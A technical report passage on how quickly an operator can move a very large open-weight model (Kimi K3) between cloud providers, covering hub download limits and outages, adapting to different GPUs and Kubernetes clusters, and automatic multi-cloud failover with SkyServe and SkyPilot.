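Hugging Face also limits how often users can request files, but downloading Kimi K3 to four nodes stays well below even the limit for users without an account. According to Hugging Face's *Hub Rate limits*, these users can make 3,000 file requests per IP address in five minutes. A free account raises this to 5,000 and a PRO account to 12,000, while the largest organisations can get 500,000. The limits apply to the number of requests, not the amount of data. Kimi K3 has 96 weight files and a few small ones, so each node needs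 roughly 100 requests, or a few hundred if the download tool makes several per file.

Hyperstack advises signing in to keep the download at full speed. Signing in is free and sensible, but the published limits alone would not have slowed an anonymous download of this size. The limits start to matter when an operator restores a large service. If each node makes 100 requests, 30 nodes behind one IP address would use up the anonymous allowance within five minutes, and 50 nodes sharing a free account would use up that account's allowance. A paid account or a single shared download solves the problem.

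### The provider's connection and disks

The provider's own internet connection can be a much tighter limit. In late July 2026, customers' large downloads to a European data centre of the GPU provider SF Compute slowed severely or stalled on weeknights, roughly between 23:00 and 07:00 UTC (SF Compute, 2026). Traffic from some outside networks was taking a congested route. A routing change on 2 August fixed this.

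A worse problem began three days later, when incoming traffic filled the data centre's internet connection. For almost 21 hours, with one brief improvement, large downloads from outside failed or ran at a fraction of their normal speed. SF Compute reported that the GPUs and the data centre's internal network worked normally throughout, as did most small transfers. An operator moving in that night could have rented machines, logged in and passed every quick check, then had to wait until the next day for the weights.

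A rush of customers from another provider could fill a connection in the same way. Hyperstack's four nodes drew 3.3 GB per second, or 26 Gbit/s. Forty nodes downloading at the same rate per node would draw 260 Gbit/s. A small provider may not have that much capacity, and its other customers also need some of what it has.

Slow disks can also delay the download. One of AWS's image tests was limited by a disk that wrote 125 MB per second. At that speed, writing 1.56 TB takes about three and a half hours, however fast the network is. Hyperstack's local disks wrote at least 1.8 GB per second. The setup in NVIDIA's guides stores the checkpoint on a volume that all nodes share over the network, and slow shared storage might explain why NVIDIA allows so much time.

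### One download or one per node

Hyperstack copied the full checkpoint to all four nodes because each GPU process reads its share of the weights from the local disk. If the provider's connection can carry all four downloads at full speed, they take no longer than a single download. If it can carry only 0.8 GB per second in total, they take 2 hours and 10 minutes instead of 33 minutes.

The shared volumes in NVIDIA's and Lambda's guides avoid this because the cluster downloads the checkpoint once and all the nodes read the same copy. Lambda's volume needs about 1.9 TB of free space. But a shared volume has to supply every node at the same time when the engine starts.

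Nodes can also pass the files on to each other. *P2P-Accelerated AI Model Downloads* (Madduri, 2026) describes how to do this with Dragonfly, an open-source tool that Alibaba originally built to distribute container images. One machine fetches the model from the hub in small pieces. As soon as a piece arrives, other nodes can copy it and share it further. In Madduri's example, downloading a 130 GB model separately to each of 200 nodes would draw 26 TB from the hub. Dragonfly reduces this to about 130 GB.

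This saving is calculated rather than timed in a test, but it follows directly from downloading the model only once. Dragonfly can't make the first copy arrive sooner, and someone has to install Dragonfly on the new cluster first. It therefore helps most when restoring a large service to its old size, and does little to speed up the first reply.

In principle, each of the four nodes in Hyperstack's cluster needs only a quarter of the weights. H Company's processes already fetch just their own shares from AWS storage. If a loader could do the same from a public hub, each node would download about 390 GB, which takes 8 minutes at 0.8 GB per second. The loader could also skip the local disk, but the operator would then have to download the weights again after every restart, so this suits an emergency better than normal operation.

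### When the hub itself has problems

All these times assume that the hub works normally, and in 2026 it sometimes did not. On 13 April, some users' downloads of large files stalled for about five and a half hours, according to Hugging Face's *All services are online* (2026). A fault in a Google Cloud region in the central United States caused the problem, which mainly affected users whose traffic went through that region.

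Most of the later problems were in Asia. On 10 June, large downloads there were slow for almost four hours, according to a notice reproduced in *Hugging Face incident* (2026) by Pingoru, a monitoring service that collects such notices. Pingoru's *Is Hugging Face down?* records that some downloads from Singapore failed in short bursts on 7 August, and that downloads in the Asia-Pacific region were slow for three days, from 22 to 25 September. The September slowdown came from reduced network capacity between cloud regions and affected files that the Singapore site didn't already hold. Downloads of such files from the same site slowed again on 13 November, according to Hugging Face's *Degraded performance* (2026).

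A popular model is less exposed to this kind of fault because someone nearby has probably downloaded it recently and the local site still has a copy. In the US benchmark, having a copy nearby on the delivery network made no difference for files of 50 GB or more. It clearly made a difference in Singapore, probably because the files otherwise had to come from much further away.

Pingoru counts 31 incidents at Hugging Face since April 2026, typically lasting three hours, including some in services unrelated to downloads. None of the download problems above was worldwide, so an operator could usually have avoided them by downloading in another region and copying the files across. A move that depends on one hub still has a small chance of being delayed by several hours.

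### Mirrors and copies already held

A second hub removes most of that risk. The model card in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* links to both Hugging Face and ModelScope, Alibaba's model hub. Dragonfly can download from either, and according to Madduri the two commands differ only in the address. Another user's repository on Hugging Face also holds the same weight files and Moonshot's description of the model. That copy would help if Moonshot or Hugging Face took down the original, but not if Hugging Face's delivery network failed.

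Some clouds keep their own copies of popular models. In November 2025, Hugging Face's *Building for an Open Future* announced a gateway that stores Hugging Face models inside Google Cloud, so customers there don't have to download them over the internet. Google Cloud's *Hundreds of thousands of AI models on Hugging Face* says faster downloads are already available to developers on two of its services. Neither company gives a speed, so the time saved for a model of Kimi K3's size is unclear.

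The operator can save the most time by already having a copy of the weights at the new provider. At the 9 GB per second that AWS reached from its own storage, reading 1.56 TB takes just under three minutes, and the weights can go straight to the GPUs. This would replace Hyperstack's 32-minute download and most of its 5 minutes of loading. If machines are available, the whole move could then take around 20 minutes or less. The operator has to choose the provider in advance and pay to store 1.56 TB there, but this costs far less than keeping 32 GPUs on standby.

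A copy at a third company helps less. It protects against an outage or a takedown at the hub, but the weights still have to cross the internet and the new provider's connection, so the download takes about as long as it would from the hub.

Hyperstack deletes a node's large local disk, including any copy of the model on it, when the customer gives up the node. Customers also can't save a spot machine as an image, so if the provider takes its spot machines back, the operator has to download all 1.56 TB again on the replacements. Using spot machines saved $16 an hour in this run, but repeating the download alone would cost $34.

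### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI released the weights of a newer version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in early November 2026. Like K3, it has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion of them per token, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). If Moonshot also kept the four-bit format, the checkpoint is again about 1.56 TB and the download times above still apply.

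A stored copy of Kimi K3 is unlikely to shorten the download of K3.1 Pro. Moonshot trained the new version further on coding, research and long agent tasks, and further training usually changes weights throughout a model. Few of the 64 KB chunks would be identical in both versions, so an operator who keeps a copy ready for a move would have to download nearly the whole checkpoint again with each new release.

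## Adapting a deployment to different GPUs and clusters

An operator that has to move quickly may end up with different GPUs. It still has its container image and Kubernetes configuration, but these contain settings chosen for the old machines. Finding settings that work well on the new ones can take days, even for specialists.

The launch of Kimi K3 is a good test case because many companies had to fit the same model to different machines at the same time. In *Kimi K3 from day zero*, Umans, a small company that sells access to open-weight models, describes how it had K3 online before the end of the model's release day, 27 July 2026, without advance access. It made the model generally available on 1 August.

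### Five days at Umans

Umans started with two nodes of eight Nvidia B200 GPUs each. One node has 1,536 GB of GPU memory, about 25 GB less than K3's weights alone, so two is the minimum. The company used vLLM in a layout it already ran for other models. Within a day, the deployment was passing tests of tool calls, the structured requests a model makes to use other software. It later answered a prompt of 1,047,888 tokens, almost the full context window, though the first token took 151 seconds to arrive.

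However, the pair could safely serve only two agent sessions at once. When Umans tried four and eight, the KV cache filled to 95–98% and the sessions stopped making progress. Sixteen B200s for two users is no basis for a business, so Umans went on to test other layouts, five in total. It gave each one prompts of 8,192 tokens, asked for answers of 1,000 tokens, and cleared the cache between rounds. These were the highest speeds:

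| Machines | Layout | Output, tokens/s | Per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 B200 nodes | vLLM or SGLang | 400–430 | 25–27 |
| 1 B300 node | SGLang, whole model on one node | 907 | 113 |
| 2 B300 nodes | SGLang, prefill on one node and decoding on the other | 1,163 | 73 |

The B300 is a newer GPU with 288 GB of memory, so the whole model fits on one node. Serving 16 requests at once, it produced 69 tokens per second per GPU, compared with 23 for the B200. Umans puts the rent of a B300 at about 1.4 times that of a B200, so it is much cheaper per token.

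The B300's advantage is smaller in other tests. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* reports 6,083 tokens per second per GPU for agents writing code, while SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B200* reports 3,976, which makes the B300 about 1.5 times as fast. These totals probably include prompt tokens, many of them reused from the cache, which would explain why they are so much higher than Umans' figures. At that ratio, the B300's higher rent cancels most of the gain, so one benchmark is not a good reason to turn down a B200 offer.

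Umans chose the pair of B300 nodes for production. The pair passed the company's tests on 29 July, two days after the release, and completed its first 33 real requests without a failure. With 64 requests at once, every user got at least 32 tokens per second. The first reply came within a day of the release, a usable service after two days and general availability after five.

### The same GPUs with different settings

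Changing the software layout can also make room for more users without adding machines. On the same two B200 nodes, the vLLM layout had room in memory for 3.3 million tokens of conversation, while an SGLang layout had room for 22.7 million. The SGLang layout could therefore hold about 150 sessions of 150,000 tokens each, although Umans calculated this from memory capacity and did not test it with 150 users.

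Most of the difference probably comes from how the engine divides the KV cache. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* explains that when an engine splits every layer across several GPUs, each GPU must keep a full copy of the part of K3's cache that grows with the conversation. SGLang can instead divide this part by token position. With 16 GPUs, the first stores tokens 1, 17, 33 and so on, and the second stores tokens 2, 18, 34 and so on. Each GPU computes its share of the attention step, and then the GPUs combine their results. On eight GPUs, dividing the cache this way makes room for about 7.9 times as many tokens.

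Umans still recommends vLLM on B200s for interactive use, because each session ran faster there. The right layout depends on whether the operator wants a few fast sessions or many slower ones.

Settings that help on one set of machines can do harm on another. In speculative decoding, a small draft model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one step. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* reports that this raised the speed for a single user from 118 to 370 tokens per second on 16 GB300 GPUs. On Umans' B200 pair, running SGLang with eight requests at once, a draft model cut total output by 27%, from 174 to 127 tokens per second, and left room for only a fifth as many tokens of conversation. GPUs serving one user have spare capacity for checking wrong guesses, but with eight requests the checking takes capacity away from generating tokens for the others.

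### What Baseten's preparation bought

Baseten, another company that serves models to customers, got the K3 weights from Moonshot AI before the release. According to Baseten's *How to build a day-0 API for Kimi K3*, its engineers first got the model to generate a token, using pre-release versions of vLLM and SGLang. They then checked the quality of the answers, compared configurations, worked on speed and deployed the model at scale. They also wrote a new tokenizer that was up to 18 times as fast as a standard one on long prompts.

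Baseten chose Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs joined by a very fast network. One replica of K3 takes eight GPUs, so each rack holds nine replicas, and Baseten had multiple racks in several regions and clouds. On release day, Baseten could sell access to the model with image input and the full context window, while Umans had only a pre-release version.

The preparation may not have reduced the amount of work. Baseten did this preparation before the release, when no customer was waiting, but doesn't say how long it took.

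Umans also relied on preparation by others. vLLM (2026) published a preview of its K3 support on 22 July, five days before the weights came out, and the SGLang developers had worked with Moonshot AI and NVIDIA. Both engines needed substantial new code. In 69 of K3's 93 attention layers, the model overwrites a fixed-size memory with every token instead of adding to a growing cache, so the engines had to handle caching differently. None of SGLang's existing code for the expert layers, which hold most of the weights, worked without changes.

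A small company probably could not have written all this between the release and the end of the day. Umans credits the engine developers for its quick start. It also already had suitable machines and a serving system in use. Umans' *DeepSeek V4 Pro DSpark* describes a public trial of another very large model that the company had run two weeks earlier.

### Fluent answers can still be wrong

A server can give sensible replies and still have serious faults. Moonshot AI publishes a set of tests, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, because companies running identical weights got different benchmark results. Baseten says most such faults come from the server's front end, the code that prepares prompts and interprets the model's output, and fewer come from compressing the weights.

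The cloud company DigitalOcean also launched K3 on release day, and its first run of the verifier returned 30 failures. 26 of them occurred because the server didn't support giving the model new tools during a conversation. It accepted such requests without an error, but the model could never use the tools. A simple test prompt, such as asking K3 to introduce itself, would not have revealed the problem.

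The server also rejected any temperature (the setting for how random the answers are) other than 1. K3 always uses 1 internally, but it is supposed to accept any value from 0 to 1, so programs that sent 0.6 got an error. DigitalOcean fixed these problems and passed all the tests.

Such fixes are part of the software, so an operator can take them to the next provider, but they may not carry over to a different engine. In Umans' tests of tool calls, K3 passed 44 of 44 cases with vLLM on the B200s and 42 of 44 with SGLang on the B300s. Both failures were the same minor case, but an operator who switches engines during a move should rerun the tests.

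### What the container and the Kubernetes description leave out

The first thing to check is whether the new GPUs have enough memory for the model. vLLM lists the smallest set-ups for K3 as 8 B300s, 8 AMD MI355Xs or 16 B200s. A deployment description that requests eight GPUs therefore works on a B300 node but fails on a B200 node, although both have eight. Older GPUs can also work if there are enough of them, as Hyperstack's set-up with 32 H100s shows.

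GPUs also differ in the number formats they support. B200s and B300s can compute directly with K3's MXFP4 weights, but on H100s the engine has to convert the weights to a larger format as it runs. For Huawei's Ascend chips, vLLM's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* links to a separate checkpoint on ModelScope. An operator moving to those chips would have to download that checkpoint even if it already had a copy of the original.

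The GPU driver runs on the host machine, not in the container. vLLM built its K3 image only for CUDA 13, which requires Nvidia driver r580 or newer. On a machine with the older r575 driver, the operator has to upgrade the driver or build vLLM from source. Upgrading is simple for someone who controls the whole machine. But on a Kubernetes service where the provider manages the nodes, the customer may have to choose another node type or ask for help.

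Large models also depend on the network between GPUs. Some clusters connect nodes with NVLink, Nvidia's fast link, and others use RDMA, which lets one machine read another's memory without involving the processor. vLLM needs a different option for each. One of its fastest methods for K3's expert layers works across nodes only with NVLink.

NVIDIA's Kubernetes guide for K3 is written for NVL72 racks and has separate commands for GB200 and GB300 GPUs. One version spreads a single replica over 16 GB200s in four nodes and uses ComputeDomains, an addition to Kubernetes for such racks, to describe the NVLink connections. An operator with ordinary eight-GPU nodes would have to rewrite that version.

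Smaller details can also keep a deployment from starting. vLLM's guide for running K3 on several AMD nodes requires the operator to fill in each machine's address, network interface name and RDMA device names. An interface called `eth0` at one provider can have a different name at another. The operator also has to open about 20 network ports between the machines. The usual health checks don't test the RDMA connection, so vLLM recommends sending a real request through the whole system and looking for transfer errors in the logs.

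Storage has a similar problem with names. A Kubernetes description usually specifies a disk by its storage class, such as "fast-ssd", and each cluster has its own list of classes. If the new cluster has no class of that name, the disk is never created and the container can't start. Even if the class exists, its disks may be much slower than those in the old cluster.

Most of these corrections change only a line or two of text, but finding them takes longer because some errors appear only late in startup. At Hyperstack's 11 minutes per start, six failed attempts would take more than an hour. Ready-made instructions for the new provider avoid much of this delay. Google Cloud, for example, publishes recipes for K3 that it has tested with its own GPUs, storage and engines.

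### Moving to AMD GPUs

An operator can also move K3 from Nvidia to AMD GPUs without converting the weights. vLLM supported the AMD MI355X from release day, with the same basic command as for the B300. DigitalOcean launched on both Nvidia B300s and AMD MI350Xs, with help from both manufacturers. It managed the two types with llm-d, an open-source system that can run one service on a mixture of GPUs.

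Moving to AMD GPUs need not reduce speed much either. Umans cites tests by Wafer, another inference company, in which one node of eight AMD MI355Xs reached 952 tokens per second, compared with 498 for two B200 nodes and 1,568 for one B300 node. If B300s are sold out, AMD may be a better choice than older Nvidia GPUs.

The software around the model changes more. The operator needs a different container image, built for ROCm, AMD's counterpart to CUDA. Several options recommended for Nvidia's newer GPUs don't work on AMD, including the code that handles attention with a compressed KV cache. According to vLLM, one AMD setting can corrupt the output without causing an error if it is used by itself. vLLM's release-day AMD image lacked fixes that the guide's current set-up depends on, so the guide now uses a newer build. An operator who kept the original image for emergencies would have the wrong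 one. It makes sense to run the full set of tests after a move to AMD, before letting users back in.

### What Kubernetes AI conformance certifies

Kubernetes is so common that many operators will find it at both their old and new providers. *Kubernetes Is Strengthening its Position as the AI Platform of Choice* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) cites a survey in which 66% of organisations hosting generative AI models used Kubernetes for inference. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), the nonprofit that hosts the Kubernetes project, is trying to make Kubernetes clusters more alike.

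CNCF's *New initiative targets cloud native AI portability and reliability across environments* (2025) announced a certificate for Kubernetes platforms that run AI. As Google's *Kubernetes goes AI-First* (2026) explains, a platform has to pass the ordinary Kubernetes tests first and then meet extra requirements. Sabbour and Zhang (2025), in *AI Conformant Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS) clusters*, list nine for Kubernetes 1.34. Three of them are particularly useful in a move:

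- A description can ask for a GPU by its properties, such as memory, and not only for a number of GPUs.
- The cluster can start a group of containers only when there is room for all of them. Otherwise three nodes of a four-node replica could sit idle while waiting for the fourth.
- The cluster adds GPU nodes when containers are waiting for them, provided the provider has any.

The other six requirements cover routing, scaling the number of replicas, two kinds of monitoring, secure access to GPUs and support for the add-ons that manage AI workloads. CNCF (2026) added requirements for Kubernetes 1.35, including faster communication between containers and support for running prefill and decoding separately. The list now has twelve requirements, according to Cozystack (2026), whose platform met them in September.

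Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom were among the first companies with AI-certified platforms. The number of these platforms grew from 18 in November 2025 to 31 in March 2026, and the additions included OVHcloud, JD Cloud and China Unicom Cloud. More than 100 platforms have the ordinary Kubernetes certificate, so an operator looking for available GPUs has reason to search beyond the AI-certified ones.

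The certificate also relies on the providers' own statements. According to CNCF's *Kubernetes AI Conformance*, a provider fills in a checklist and links to public evidence, and CNCF reviews the submission, usually within 10 business days. The certificate covers one product in one configuration for one year. Kuo (2026), in *[Announcement] Transitioning WG AI Conformance to a SIG Arch Subproject*, called automated tests the programme's main goal for 2026, but Cozystack still qualified by self-assessment in September.

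A deployment of a model like K3 built for one certified platform may not work on another, though Sabbour and Zhang write that an application built for one works on any other. None of their nine requirements specifies a driver version, GPU model or network type. A cluster of H100s on ordinary Ethernet can have the same certificate as a rack of GB300s, but NVIDIA's K3 guide works only on the rack. Being able to request GPUs by memory would at least keep Kubernetes from placing the model on a node that is too small, but someone still has to write a configuration for the available nodes.

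Kubernetes' own support for models that span several nodes is also still incomplete. Vaughan-Nichols reports that the feature for starting containers as a group is moving towards stable status in version 1.38, due on 16 December 2026. The feature for placing them on nodes with a fast connection to each other is at an earlier stage. For now, clusters use add-ons such as Kueue, and a deployment description written for one add-on may need changes for another.

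### From the first reply to a restored service

An operator that has already run the model on the same type of GPU can go from one replica to a full service quickly, because the settings are known and the replicas can start at the same time. If the driver and network also match and the GPUs are available, the service can be back minutes after the first reply.

A different type of GPU makes this slower, even for a well-tested model. K3 now has published instructions for most recent Nvidia and AMD data-centre GPUs, so getting a first reply from the model may take only an hour or two longer than usual. Testing the answers and measuring how many users each replica can handle probably takes the rest of the day. Umans needed two days for this, but it started when only a few companies had run the model.

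The operator may also need many more GPUs. For example, matching the output of ten B300 nodes (80 GPUs) would require 240 B200s by Umans' threefold ratio, or about 120 by SemiAnalysis' results. Finding that many could take longer than changing the settings.

Umans' two to five days are a reasonable guide for a newly released model if the serving engines support it from the start and the operator already has machines and experience. Without engine support, the model can't produce even a first reply until someone writes the missing code, which only has to happen once because the engines are open source. Umans has also published its engine versions, patches and test results for all five layouts, so the next company with the same GPUs can skip most of those five days.

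## Automatic failover between clouds with SkyServe

An operator whose deployment already works at several providers can automate moves between them with SkyServe, an open-source system from the University of California, Berkeley. SkyServe runs a model on spot GPUs in several regions and clouds. When a provider takes machines back, SkyServe starts replacements elsewhere and sends requests to the replicas that are still running, a process called failover. In tests on AWS by Mao and colleagues (EuroSys 2025), fewer than 1% of requests failed, and the service cost 43% less on average than it would have with on-demand GPUs.

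### Spot withdrawals as a daily test of migration

In October 2024, Mao and colleagues found that spot GPUs cost between 8% and 50% of the on-demand price. Google and Azure give only 30 seconds' warning before withdrawing a spot GPU and AWS gives two minutes, but none of them guarantees the warning. The team's 7-billion-parameter model took 183 seconds to start, so a replacement launched as soon as AWS gives its warning would be ready about a minute after the original GPU is withdrawn.

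A newer system, *ShuntServe* (Jeong, Song and colleagues, 2026), can barely replace a machine within the AWS warning period. It splits Llama-3.1-70B across several machines and replaces only the one about to be reclaimed. The old set-up keeps answering requests while the new machine boots and loads its share of the weights, which took 111 seconds on average. With Azure's 30-second warning, the same replacement would leave a gap of 81 seconds.

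It also depends on getting a warning. *StickyInvoc* (2026) points out that many scientific computing clusters withdraw machines instantly, so software has no time to save its work. A provider that suddenly went offline would cause the same problem.

Spot machines often last less than a day. *SkyNomad* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tracked groups of 16 spot machines with one H100 each in 13 Google Cloud locations, and counted a group as lost when Google withdrew any machine in it. In the locations it describes, the median lifetime of a group ranged from under an hour to over 20 hours. The most stable location charged close to the on-demand price, four times as much as the cheapest location.

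Running a service on spot GPUs therefore regularly tests its ability to move, because each replacement uses the credentials, container image and start-up script that an emergency move would need. If a password has expired or the image no longer starts, the operator finds out while only one replica is missing and the others are still serving requests.

Withdrawals also tend to come in groups. In a three-week record of 16 AWS machines, 83–97% of first withdrawals in a zone (a separate group of data centres within a region) were followed by another within five minutes. A service that keeps all its replicas in one zone may therefore lose a second replica while the replacement for the first is still starting. Mao and colleagues found little connection between withdrawals in different regions.

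### How SkyServe chooses where to run

SkyServe keeps one list of zones that seem to have spot GPUs and another of zones that recently withdrew or refused a machine. It starts each new replica in a zone from the first list, preferring zones where the service isn't running yet and picking the cheapest of these. If the first list has fewer than two zones, SkyServe makes all zones eligible again so that it doesn't put every replica in the last zone left.

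In the team's records, searching several regions instead of one zone raised the share of time with enough spot GPUs from 29.9% to 95.8% for A100s, and from 68.2% to 99.2% for the older V100s.

The machines of a single replica stay in one zone because they constantly exchange data, but separate replicas can be on different continents. A network round trip between the US and Europe takes about 100 milliseconds, while a large model usually takes several seconds to answer, so most users would hardly notice the added delay.

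SkyServe then runs a few more spot replicas than the traffic requires. If it loses some of them, it launches on-demand replicas while it continues to look for spot GPUs. The number of on-demand replicas is

on-demand replicas = min(N, N + E − S)

where N is the number of replicas the service needs, E is the number of spares and S is the number of spot replicas ready to answer. A service with N = 4 and E = 1 runs no on-demand replicas while all five spot replicas are ready. If it drops to three, SkyServe launches 4 + 1 − 3 = 2 on-demand replicas. It shuts them down again once enough spot replicas are ready, so the operator pays the higher price only during a shortage.

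A load balancer receives all requests at one address and passes them to the replicas. SkyServe regularly tests each replica and stops sending requests to any that don't respond properly. If the cloud provider withdraws a machine while a request is running on it, the request is lost, and according to SkyPilot's *Using Spot Instances for Serving*, the user's own program has to send it again.

### Twenty-two hours on AWS

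Mao and colleagues tested SkyServe and three other systems at the same time so that all four faced the same shortages. The runs lasted about 22 hours in total, served 133,000 requests and cost $4,100. Each replica of the main model, Llama-2-70B, ran on one machine with eight A10G GPUs. The team also tested the much smaller OPT-6.7B on four T4s. The requests followed the uneven traffic of Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare models.

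The table gives the results for Llama-2-70B. Spot GPUs in the AWS region us-west-2 were available 91–100% of the time in some runs and only 45–46% in others.

| System | Where it could run | Failed requests |
|---|---|---|
| SkyServe | Spot in three regions, with on-demand as needed | 0.34–0.62% |
| AWS Auto Scaling group | Spot in one region, plus one permanent on-demand replica | 36% when spot GPUs were scarce |
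| MArk, a research system | Spot in one region | 6.8–79% |
| AWS spot pool | Spot in one region | 49–94% |

SkyServe cost 41–44% less than using only on-demand GPUs. When spot GPUs were scarce, MArk and the AWS spot pool cost 30–37% less than SkyServe, but only because they couldn't get enough machines. On average across the tests, SkyServe improved median response time by a factor of 2.3, and 90th- and 99th-percentile response times by a factor of 2.1.

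These comparisons favor SkyServe because it could use three regions and its competitors only one. They show that one region is too few, but not how much SkyServe's own rules add. The failure rate also leaves out some slow answers. A request to Llama-2-70B counted as failed only after 100 seconds, so a user could lose a request, resend it and wait a minute for an answer without it counting as a failure.

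The team also replayed four records of real spot shortages, each covering between three days and two months. In these tests, every method could use several regions. SkyServe had the required number of replicas ready 99–100% of the time, compared with 82–99% for a method that tried one zone after another and 27–63% for one that spread replicas evenly over the zones. SkyServe cost 42–55% less than on-demand GPUs, and 5–20% more than a theoretical best plan based on knowing every shortage in advance.

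In the replays, the simpler methods could not use on-demand GPUs as a backup, and the team assumed that these GPUs were always available. In the live runs, on-demand GPUs were usually available in at least one of the three regions. SkyServe's near-perfect availability depends on this supply, which may not hold in a tighter rental market.

SkyServe can work across clouds, but these tests didn't require it to. All three live regions belonged to AWS, and each replayed record came from a single provider, either AWS or Google. The results are therefore good evidence for failover between regions of one provider, but they only show that the method is plausible for failover between providers.

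### One spare for every four replicas

Each machine that ran Llama-2-70B cost $16.30 an hour on demand and $4.90 as a spot instance. If a service needs four replicas, running them on demand costs $65.20 an hour. Running four spot replicas and one spot spare costs $24.50, or 62% less. The next table shows what happens when the provider withdraws some of the five spot replicas.

| Spot replicas lost | Replicas still answering | On-demand replicas launched | Cost per hour |
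|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | $24.50 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | $35.90 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | $47.30 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 | $65.20 |

If one replica disappears, the remaining four can carry the full load. Only users whose requests were running on the lost replica are affected, and they wait seconds or tens of seconds for a second attempt. The replacement takes at least three minutes to start, but no user has to wait for it. Without the spare, three replicas would have to handle the work of four during those minutes, and a queue could build up.

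The spare helps much less if two replicas disappear together, and not at all if all five do. It works best when every replica is in a different region. In practice, the operator saves less than 62%, because on-demand replicas made up 26–31% of SkyServe's costs in the live runs.

At $4.90 an hour, the spare costs about $3,500 a month. A spare for a model like Kimi K3, running on 32 H100s at Hyperstack, would cost $64 an hour at spot prices, or about $46,000 a month. The method saves money only where spot GPUs are much cheaper than on-demand ones. Hyperstack's spot discount is only 20%, so four spot replicas and a spare would cost 5 × $64 = $320 an hour, the same as four on-demand replicas at $80 each.

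An operator may not be able to get spot GPUs. Jeong and colleagues checked one AWS region for six days in March 2026 and found spot H100s available 28.64% of the time, but never got a B200. In Li and colleagues' Google records, at least one location almost always had spot H100s, but those machines had only one GPU each. Machines with eight GPUs, which the largest models need, are probably harder to find.

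Data transfer fees can add to the cost of moving often. Li and colleagues list fees of $0.02 to $0.14 per GB for copying data out of a cloud region, so copying out a 1.56 TB checkpoint once would cost $31 to $218. An operator of an open-weight model can avoid these fees by downloading the weights from a public hub.

### From SkyServe to SkyPilot Endpoints

SkyServe is part of SkyPilot, an open-source program for running AI work on many clouds. SkyPilot is now also a company, which raised $20 million in July 2026, according to Lazarus (2026) in *SkyPilot, from Databricks' cofounder, raises $20M to be the Switzerland of AI*. Dina (2026) reports in *SkyPilot raises $20M to be the Switzerland of AI compute* that the program can combine more than 20 clouds.

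SkyPilot's *Serving Models* calls SkyServe a beta version, suitable for internal use but not yet recommended for external or production services. Yet when SkyPilot launched SkyServe in February 2024, Chatbot Arena had already used it to answer over 800,000 requests with about ten open models. The warning doesn't cast doubt on the published measurements, but an important service might not get the same results without further work.

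For production, the company now offers SkyPilot Endpoints, which is in early access. The operator registers Kubernetes clusters at different providers, and Endpoints manages them as one pool. The operator specifies the model, the GPUs and the number of replicas in a six-line description. Endpoints then chooses a cluster with enough free GPUs and installs the serving engine, load balancing and monitoring. If a cluster fails, Endpoints recreates its replicas on healthy clusters and keeps the same web address, so customers don't have to change anything.

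SkyPilot says that storing the model in advance cuts the cold start of models with around 235 billion parameters to under a minute. It doesn't say how long recovery from the loss of a whole cluster takes. Starting the engine and loading the weights could plausibly take a minute if the image and compiled code are also in place, since AWS reached similar times for Llama-4-Scout. Recovery would take longer if the healthy clusters were full and the service had to wait for GPUs.

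Endpoints also offers cheaper spare capacity to companies that train models. Training jobs can use all the GPUs that inference doesn't need. When inference needs more, Endpoints stops some training jobs and later restarts them from their last checkpoint. In SkyPilot's demonstration on 16 H100s, 14 ran training jobs and two answered requests until traffic surged. If such a company lost one provider, it could run inference on its training GPUs at another without having to find free machines.

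Without a shared pool, someone has to do this work by hand. Baseten's *7.3 Multi-Cloud Capacity Management* describes moving workloads between separately managed clouds as tedious and error-prone. Baseten has an interest in saying so because it sells a product that solves this problem, but operators of Kimi K3 ran into mismatched drivers, disk names and network settings, which suggests that the description is accurate.

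### Accounts, credentials and quotas

All of these systems need an account, valid credentials and enough quota at every provider they might move to. SkyServe launches machines in the operator's own cloud accounts, and setup begins with a command that checks the credentials. It can't open accounts or increase quotas. Endpoints needs even more preparation, because it only uses clusters that the operator has already registered.

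In the SkyServe experiments, Mao and colleagues ran the competing systems in us-west-2 partly because they had more quota there. They also name quota as one reason spot GPUs can be unavailable. Google Cloud's *Configure elastic cross-region high availability* tells customers to make sure they have enough H100 quota before they start. It describes failover between Google's own regions, which doesn't help a customer who loses access to Google.

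SkyServe's replacement times therefore describe a prepared move, in which the operator has already done everything that requires a person at the provider.

An operator can check part of this preparation cheaply. SkyNomad launches a machine in each region every two hours to see whether the region has GPUs, then shuts it down immediately. The same test at a backup provider would also detect expired credentials or a missing quota. To find out whether 40 machines were available, the operator would have to try launching 40.

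### If a provider closes altogether

When a whole provider closes, the technical steps are the same, and a new replica at another provider takes as long to start as it would after a shortage or a power cut. However, SkyServe's failure rates probably don't apply, because they depend on regions rarely losing capacity together. A closure removes all of the provider's regions at once, along with the on-demand GPUs that SkyServe would otherwise fall back on.

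Surviving this without an interruption takes more spare replicas. If a service needs N replicas and spreads what it runs evenly over k providers, losing one provider removes 1/k of them, so the operator has to run N × k / (k − 1) replicas to keep N running. For a service that needs four, the numbers are as follows, assuming every provider charges the same price.

| Providers | Replicas to run | Llama-2-70B, spot | Kimi K3, spot |
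|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | $39.20 per hour | $512 per hour |
| 3 | 6 | $29.40 per hour | $384 per hour |
| 5 | 5 | $24.50 per hour | $320 per hour |

One spare for every four replicas is therefore enough only if the service uses five providers. With two providers, the operator has to run twice as many replicas as the traffic requires. For Llama-2-70B at the 2024 prices, that would still be 40% cheaper than four on-demand replicas. For Kimi K3 at Hyperstack's prices, it would be 60% more expensive, and many operators would probably accept an hour-long interruption instead.

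SkyServe's published rules don't ensure such a spread. They are based on zones and prices, not providers, so all five replicas could end up in different zones of the cheapest provider. An operator worried about a closure has to divide the replicas deliberately, for example by running a separate service at each provider. The operator should also remove a closed provider from the list of allowed locations. Otherwise SkyServe may keep trying that provider whenever it makes all zones eligible again.

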